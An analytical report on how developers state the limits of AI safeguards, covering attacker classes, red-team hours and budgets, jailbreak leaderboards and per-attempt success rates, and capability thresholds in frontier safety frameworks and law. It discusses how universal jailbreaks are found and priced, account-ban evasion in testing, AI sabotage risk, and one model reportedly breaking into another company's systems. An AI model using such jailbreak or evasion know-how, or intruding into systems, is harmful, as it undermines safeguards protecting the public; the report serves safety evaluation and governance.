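Classes of attacker are coarse. The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, from $10,000 to $1 million, so a company that can stop three professionals with $100,000, but not ten with $1 million, can claim only SL2. RAND accepts this loss of detail because policymakers and companies need a common vocabulary. Companies that want more precision can add their own figures. The Common Criteria already lets the author of a security claim specify the attacker's skill, equipment and other factors separately instead of naming a band.

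A more serious objection is that AI tools can make the attackers in a class stronger without changing the name of the class. Suppose an AI agent lets a layman carry out the gateway attack in three days. Time then scores 1 point and expertise 0. Equipment also scores 0 if the evaluator treats a commercially available agent as standard. The attacker still needs the confidential document (3) and some access to the gateway (4), so the total falls from 24 to 8, which is Basic. The unchanged gateway would now fail at every assurance level but would still be certified as resistant to Moderate attackers.

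Evaluators knew about this problem before AI agents existed. The Common Criteria's guidance mentions that people sometimes create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely online. An AI agent could have a broader effect because it can help with attacks for which nobody has written a tool.

RAND's classes can drift in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026, although $1,000 bought far more capable AI assistance by then. Headcount and budget can also indicate different classes. The AI attack on HAWK, for example, had a single non-expert supervisor, which suggests a low class, but it cost ten times the OC2 budget. Anthropic's ASL-3 list is even harder to keep up to date because it identifies most attackers by occupation or motive. The label "hacktivist" would still apply if hacktivists became as capable as a crime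 syndicate.

Defenders of attacker classes can reply that developers should define each class by what its members can do with current tools. RAND's wording already allows for this. RAND defines OC3 operations as roughly comparable to, or less capable than, those of ten experienced professionals, and treats this definition as overriding the class's title. A hobbyist whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals therefore counts as OC3. But the definition does not specify which tools the ten professionals have. If they have AI agents too, the hobbyist may drop to a lower class, and each class comes to represent more capability as the technology improves.

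Developers could measure movement between attacker tiers with the test that Goemans and colleagues designed for inability arguments. The test checks whether a model raises attackers in one tier to the level of the next. A developer would give novices the best tools on the market and compare their performance with that of unaided members of the next tier. If the two groups did equally well, the developer would move the novices up to that tier.

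This works best for familiar kinds of attack. Developers cannot write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and on revising the safety case when the threat changes. Even a class with a fully up-to-date definition can mislead a reader about risk. Suppose a company's defences stop OC3 attackers, and AI agents then enable thousands of criminals to mount OC4 operations. The claim to stop OC3 would still be true, but many more people could then steal the weights.

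Adding a date and a list of tools to the definition of an attacker class would keep its meaning stable, but would not update old test results. A company that tested its defences against novices in 2024, before novices had capable agents, would have to retest them before claiming to stop novices in 2026.

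## Stating the limit as the time and money a red team spent

A developer can also state a safeguard's limit as the effort testers put into defeating it, such as 500 hours of work or $10,000 in fees. Unlike a general description of a class of attacker, this figure comes from an actual trial, so a reader can compare it with what an attacker would be willing to spend.

The most detailed proposal for doing this is the example safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in 2025 with the AI Security Institute. It concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The company can't use an inability argument, so it argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, T. It sets T by turning a qualitative risk level from its own safety framework into a number, such as expected deaths or financial losses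 per year.

### Measuring how long safeguards delay a novice

The attacker in the example is a novice working alone with less than $30,000. The model counts only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks, on the assumption that nobody could cause harm on this scale faster. The company's safeguards are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks for new accounts, bans for suspicious users, and daily retraining against newly discovered jailbreaks.

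Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests to represent what the novice would need to ask. A harmful project of this kind takes many answers, so one lucky answer helps the novice very little. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on harmful requests in general. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly as a method that takes trivial effort to apply and turns any question into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access would.

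A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members have at least the access, information and resources of a novice, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They can word the requests as they like and start with the easiest, whereas a real novice needs the answers in a particular order. This freedom makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The red team sees the score and can try again, but a novice with wrong instructions might lose weeks before noticing.

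For each tester, the company plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. One tester might fulfil two requests in the first 40 hours, none in the next 60, and then 30 in quick succession after finding a universal jailbreak. A summary such as "100 hours of testing" would not show that jump. The company combines the testers' curves into a single trend and extends it beyond the hours they worked.

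Bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes 15 hours, a tester who works for 50 hours and triggers four bans scores 110 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

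The company also has to adapt its daily retraining for the test. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next update, but experts in the example judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. The company therefore updates the tested system after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

### Turning the delay into expected harm

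Whether 110 hours is enough depends on how many people would persist that long and what they would then achieve. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as the problem that the safety case is meant to solve: developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for deciding whether to release a model. Clymer and colleagues get from one to the other with what they call an uplift model. It estimates expected annual harm as

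R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The company calculates R with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. The uplift is R for the guarded assistant minus R for no assistant. (In the paper's formula for the case with no assistant, p(t) is the curve for the unguarded one. This is apparently a misprint, since the text defines a separate curve.)

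The red team's results come in through p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, and the safeguards add E(r) days to the work of getting r requests answered. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, so the safeguards reduce harm only if some novices give up in the meantime.

As an invented example, suppose 50 novices a year start a project that requires 180 answers, at three a day. Those who finish have a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion, and those who stop early have no chance of causing one. With an unguarded assistant the project takes 60 days, and 20% of the novices would persist that long, so the expected number of disasters is 50 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year. The red team finds that the safeguards add 120 days. Only 2% of novices would persist for the full 180 days, which reduces the expected number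 to 0.02 a year. If 0.01 disasters a year are expected without any AI assistant, the uplift is $1.9 billion a year for the unguarded assistant and $100 million for the guarded one. A company with a threshold of $200 million could release the guarded version.

Now suppose that real novices are better than the testers at evading safeguards, so the safeguards add only 60 days, and 6% of novices would persist for the resulting 120 days. Expected disasters rise to 0.06 a year and the uplift rises to $500 million, well over the threshold. The company would have the same test results and calculation, but it would be wrong to release the model.

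Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a helpful assistant might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. A cautious developer would allow for them by raising *a*. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes, and that novices send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one.

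The researchers describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think even an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The uncertainty is greatest in the experts' estimates. If two experts disagree tenfold about the damage from a successful attack, their estimates of uplift also differ tenfold, whatever the red team found. The red team's hours are therefore much firmer evidence than the final figure for expected harm, and a developer that publishes only that figure makes its claim harder to check.

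### A forecast for one month

Once the model is released, far more people can look for ways around the safeguards, and they can share what they find. The company in the example therefore keeps its red team working throughout deployment and has it search for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale. If the uplift model predicts that risk will exceed T, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

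Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices start their projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed an unguarded assistant allows. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a company that responded within one month would have had two months to spare.

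The company's claim therefore covers about a month at a time. Each round of testing has to show that risk will stay below T over the next month even if the safeguards fail completely. This works only for harmful projects that take a long time. If someone could do the damage within days, or with a handful of answers, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. The company must also be willing to cut off paying customers if it can't repair the safeguards in time, and the red team's results provide no evidence of that willingness.

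### The claims behind the result

The safety case breaks the argument into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. These are the ones that connect the trial to real attackers:

| Claim | Evidence in the example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The requests represent what novices would ask | Judgement of threat experts | Novices take a route to harm that the experts missed |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, apart from bans, which have their own test | Only the timing of the retraining differs | A later update weakens a filter |
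| Testers are more competent on average than novices, as well resourced and well motivated | Hiring criteria, pay and access | More skilled attackers take an interest |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | Experts judge it unable to fake good behaviour reliably | A newer model can |
| The company will act within a month | Its written policies | It notices late, or hesitates |

The claim about testers matters most, because the curve measures only how long those particular people took. To support it, the company hires contractors with credentials in evading safeguards and pays them large sums for success. It gives them no shares, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay a release, and it drops those who perform much worse than the rest. Apart from its routine retraining, it does not train the safeguards on the red team's prompts, because the filters might then become good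 at stopping only these testers.

Even so, the claim compares averages. A product with millions of users will attract some people who are much better than the average tester. If one of them finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, the company has underestimated a single attacker, but if that person publishes it, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everybody, however unskilled the average novice is at jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues handle this with continuous testing and the one-month rule. The testers' hours are therefore evidence mainly about novices who work alone, and the company has to react quickly to shared jailbreaks.

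This procedure adds detail to the five steps in the AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation. First, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. Second, it describes the safeguards. The institute sorts these into safeguards that stop users getting harmful help from the system, those that keep users from accessing it at all, and those that maintain the other safeguards over time. The developer then gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

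The institute also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. In the example, the company hires the testers, selects the experts and sets the threshold. An outside reviewer could check each of these choices, starting with how the testers' skills compare with those of the people they represent.

### What "held" means on FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four leading models and expresses their strength in dollars. The researchers used a toolkit that combines 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, into complete jailbreaks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five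 domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

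FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), summarises this by saying that two models broke for under $300 each, while the other two held, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The last figure, more exactly $14,200, is a statistical estimate of the least that an attacker using the same method would have to spend, not the amount FAR.AI spent attacking each of the models that held.

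The estimate relies on a standard rule for trials with no successes. If 0.3% of possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random draws would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). A tester who finds none in 1,000 draws can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 330 draws on average to find one. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of bound into dollars, and add that the true cost could be arbitrarily high because the pool may contain no universal jailbreak.

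The true cost could also be much lower for an attacker who uses another method. The researchers deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. "Held" therefore means that 1,500 fixed combinations failed to produce a universal jailbreak. Even if the $14,200 figure were correct, the novice in the example safety case may have more than twice that to spend, so it would not show that the two models could withstand that novice.

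The low prices cover only the fees for querying the models, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without it, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices. The prices also leave out an expert's labour. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. If both kinds cost the same to run, expert guidance would cut the price of a universal jailbreak from $58 to about $5, and the attacker would then be spending mostly on the expert's time.

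The price also depends on how the attacker tests candidates. The $278 for Gemini is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The researchers also modelled an attacker who needs only one, tries each candidate on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on about a hundred. This attacker would pay $307 to $581, depending on the domain, or $1,900 to $6,200 without the eight-request check. Both ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Gemini. All three methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

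The announcement claims more than the technical report in one respect. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

That result for biology is uncertain because the automated grader missed a third of the biological answers that human reviewers judged harmful. If its misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would have scored about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been perfectly even, since the grader recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the finding of no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than the same finding in cyber, where the grader missed only 11%. Timm and colleagues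 accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but found no sign that this affected the comparison between models.

Together with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art defences so that no known or easily found version of a listed set of common jailbreaks works reliably on requests about mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken by methods that competitors already block, but FAR.AI acknowledges that a model may pass and still be insecure. The standard therefore sets a minimum tested limit for every developer and leaves open how far beyond it the claimed range may go.

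### The chance of success per attempt

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers newer models and uses a different measure, the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.

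Attackers can try more than once, so their overall chance of success can be higher than 1.4%. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table below applies this formula to the two chemical figures and to the lowest and highest rates in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November.

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance |
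|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (contest) | 11.4% | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (chemical) | 5.7% | 12 | 52 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (chemical) | 1.4% | 50 | 213 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (contest) | 0.3% | 231 | 998 |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need only a few hundred attempts to get past even the safeguard with the best figure in the table, and a program could make that many in an afternoon. But attempts are not independent, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

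A randomly chosen attacker would need more than 12 attempts to have a 50% chance of success if some attackers have almost no chance. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 57% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average rate is still 5.7%, but a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success within 12 attempts is only about 10%, and further attempts barely raise it. Something similar happens when one person repeats the same kind of attempt, because a filter that has blocked it once will probably block it again.

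Success in Gray Swan's contests appears to be very uneven, based on its figures. In one tally, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If every message had the same chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, achieved any, and they averaged 133 each. Many of the others may have sent a few messages and left, so it is unclear from the tally how much of the difference was due to skill and how much to persistence. In either case, a developer that reported "4,508 red teamers" would overstate how many people had seriously tested its model.

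Attackers who learn as they go would need fewer attempts than the table shows. Someone who studies the refusals can make the fiftieth attempt much better than the first. Once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed.

This matters a great deal for a project that needs many answers, such as the invented one above, which required 180. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, a novice would need about 12,900 attempts to collect them all. A novice with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 180. A success rate per attempt doesn't distinguish between a model that occasionally gives a single answer it should refuse and one with a rare but reusable weakness, even though the second is far more dangerous.

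The defender also affects how many attempts an attacker gets. If a company bans each user after five attempts, and new accounts are hard to open, a 1.4% success rate per attempt gives a lone attacker about a 7% chance of at least one success. With a thousand attackers, the company should expect about 70 successes. With no bans and an automated attacker, at least one success is close to certain. A developer that quotes a rate per attempt therefore needs to say how many attempts it expects an attacker to make and what each one costs.

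It also needs to define an attempt. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt in the contest tally, but its chemical and biological benchmarks include multi-turn attacks, so an attempt there can presumably involve several messages.

### What other reports state about the attacker

Publishers describe their attackers in such different terms that readers often cannot compare one result with another.

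| Published result | Measure | What it states about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues on four models | Dollars in model fees | Random search or expert guidance, with FAR.AI's toolkit |
| FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate | Low skill; ordinary access through the developer's interface |
| Gray Swan's contests | Breaks per message | Members of the public, competing for prizes |
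| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals on a set task | Outside testers; 18 days; some versions with safeguards removed |

The DeepSeek result is the easiest to interpret. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested. One successful jailbreak was already public and had been written for the previous model. A reader doesn't need to know the hours or budget of such weak attackers to conclude that the safeguards would not stop stronger ones, but those details matter much more when attackers fail.

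A red team's result can depend on which versions of a system it can access. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, lists which safeguards were active in each version tested. One early version, with its biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start, so a test of the complete system alone would have missed the weakness that the filters were compensating for. The report also gives dates, from first access on 26 October to the final report on 13 November. Those eighteen calendar days set an upper limit on the testing time, but the work could have been done by one part-time tester or a large team.

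System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often include static tests, in which evaluators run a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations. Static tests make it easy to compare models, but their scores can't be converted into hours or dollars because there is no attacker who could think for longer or spend more. The AI Security Institute accepts both static tests and red-teaming as evidence, although only red-teaming can establish a tested limit in terms of effort.

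Some developers report the hours their red teams spent. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper whose title refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". A total like this needs a breakdown, because 3,000 hours could mean 300 people working for ten hours each or three people working for 1,000 hours each. The three people are more likely to find an attack that takes weeks to develop, while the 300 are more likely to include someone with an unusual idea.

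Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses, can help estimate how much a jailbreak costs to find. The company in the example safety case runs one throughout deployment. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay. An unclaimed reward is some evidence that a jailbreak costs more than that to find, provided that skilled people knew about the offer and believed the company would pay. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That total is ten times the budget of the novice in the example, but competitors divide it, so the prize that one person can realistically expect to win is a better guide to how hard that person will work.

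An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence if people who find jailbreaks do not report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they find. If they are right, a company that relies on a bounty to keep its monthly forecast current may learn later than others that its safeguards have failed.

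Companies may come to describe successful jailbreaks in the same terms. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, much as security professionals score software flaws. The grades would help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they would not apply to a red team that found no jailbreaks. Its report would still need to give the testers' hours, skill, access and rewards.

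## Stating the limit as a capability threshold in frontier safety frameworks

The hours a red team spends attacking a safeguard are evidence of how it fared against those particular attackers. Frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for managing severe risks, instead define the limit by the model's capabilities, listing the thresholds at which it needs stronger safeguards. They rarely specify an attacker's hours, budget or number of attempts alongside these thresholds, so a reader must infer the limit of the present safeguards from the next threshold up.

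Suppose a framework has two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can help a novice make a known weapon, and the upper one when it can replace a leading specialist in designing a new weapon. The developer uses one set of safeguards for models between the two thresholds. The claimed range of those safeguards therefore runs from the lower threshold to the upper, and their margin is the distance from the current model's capability to the upper threshold.

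The developer can choose both thresholds without testing any attackers, so the same filter may not be adequate across the whole range. A criminal who jailbreaks a model that has just passed the lower threshold gets basic help, while a model just short of the upper threshold gives almost specialist-level help. That help is worth far more time and money to obtain, so the likely attackers are stronger near the upper threshold, even though the required safeguards are the same.

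### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table lists them as of the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework.

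| Company | Known chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | The model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Critical: a superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
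| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

Thresholds for the same ability can be far apart. Suppose AI tools cut the time a company needs for each generation of models from 20 weeks to ten. That would double the rate of progress and could meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's Critical threshold on speed would require a cut to four weeks. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

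The safeguards differ too. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, vetting of users exempt from the filters, bug bounties and controls against theft. The filters must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block jailbreaks. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and it applies the same test to a Critical model during development. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release and recommends a RAND security level for the model's weights.

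The weapons thresholds name the people the model would help. The phrase "basic technical background" describes how much science they know, but not how well they can jailbreak a filter or how much they could pay someone else to do it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry come closest to stating an adversary's strength, though they name classes of attacker without specifying hours or budgets. For known weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For automated research, the argument should cover teams backed by leading states and insiders up to and including the chief executive.

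Anthropic does not promise to meet all these recommendations itself. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. The ASL-3 security standard, as Anthropic last defined it in 2025, did not cover attacks by state programmes that target the company.

For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. If the red team then failed to break a safeguard, outsiders could better understand the tested limit by comparing the team with a known group of outside attackers. But the comparison would not cover state programmes, which have no reason to enter a bug bounty.

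A framework also states no limit for a danger it leaves out. For example, none of Anthropic's four thresholds is for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first found a model at its Critical level.

### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold it then called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that set this threshold with version 3.0, which has no threshold at that level.

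Anthropic kept most of the old threshold's purpose, although the change looks like removing a threshold just before a model reaches it. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required the company to identify the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Under version 3, Anthropic recommends a similar argument once a model has enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write sabotage reports for more capable models whether or not they crossed the old threshold.

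Anthropic then revised the remaining threshold for automated research twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years give a gain of 81×, so doubled progress would mean an 81× gain in one year.

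Since Version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed only if AI progress is twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The sustained rate has to cover at least three generations of models. If a chip shortage would have halved the usual rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI would be responsible for half the progress.

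Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may continue. The reasoning is sound for a threshold about acceleration, but a company in this position would still rely on AI for much of its research, and the AI would have many opportunities for sabotage. Protection against sabotage would have to come from the sabotage threshold or from the alternative test of whether models could replace the research staff.

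Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's February risk report had described the danger as moderately resourced groups, such as expert-backed teams, creating weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. To meet the threshold, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole project with the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

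Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The revision is stricter about damage, because less destructive weapons now count, but it may be looser about ability, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its specialist. The new wording makes the test more concrete, because evaluators can ask whether a team with the model performs as well as a team with the specialist.

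### What the European Code and Californian law require

Under the European Code of Practice, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, normally in terms of measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The safeguards must be robust to adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, and the security goal must name the threat actors it covers. The Code does not specify how strong any of these adversaries are.

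Before releasing a model, a signatory also has to give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release. The report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If later training, new tools or a serious incident undermines the justification, the signatory has to update the report. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

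The Code lets each signatory choose the size of the margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why a number would be hard to prescribe. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In principle, a model that passed the tests could be scaled up sixfold before becoming dangerous. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. In October 2024, it said that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind and replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the model.

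Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, apply safeguards and decide whether those safeguards are adequate. They must also explain how they assess the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. The law doesn't require a safety margin or a description of the attackers that a safeguard can withstand.

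SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a later version of a model if the developer has changed the model substantially, and the developer's framework must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

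The thresholds in a company's best-known policy may not be the ones it uses to comply with these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address both the Californian law and the European Code, may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles the legal definitions in separate documents. An outsider who wants to know whether a revised threshold has any legal effect therefore has to check at least two documents for each company.

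### Thresholds set before the model exists

A developer cannot red-team a safeguard against a model it hasn't built, but it can set a capability threshold and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. It makes that decision before it has spent heavily on the model and before customers are waiting. Employees can then cite the threshold as a reason to object to a release, and outsiders can use it to hold the company to account.

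OpenAI applied a threshold in this way to its Astra model. It published the first version of its framework in December 2023, when no model was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. One of the two ways a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out this capability in Astra. It paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including in training and evaluation.

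OpenAI triggered the safeguards because an inability argument had failed, before it had established that Astra was that capable. Later tests confirmed the concern. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI classified Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

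The safeguards added computing overhead and delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after one of its other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold does not explain the whole slowdown.

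OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The threshold had led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were strong enough. OpenAI reported that, in its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters. The comparison suggests an improvement, but neither figure measures how skilled or persistent an attacker the whole system would stop.

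Anthropic's thresholds now bind it less than they used to. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

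Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both for models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay as needed if all the competitors that have or will soon have one can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's own safeguards do not yet match theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which may well be the most likely case, since leading companies often release comparable models within months of each other. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases.

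### Vague wording and moving thresholds

*Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, supported frameworks of this kind but found them "underspecified" and "insufficiently conservative". The current wording still leaves much to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, how many hardened systems count as "many", or when OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

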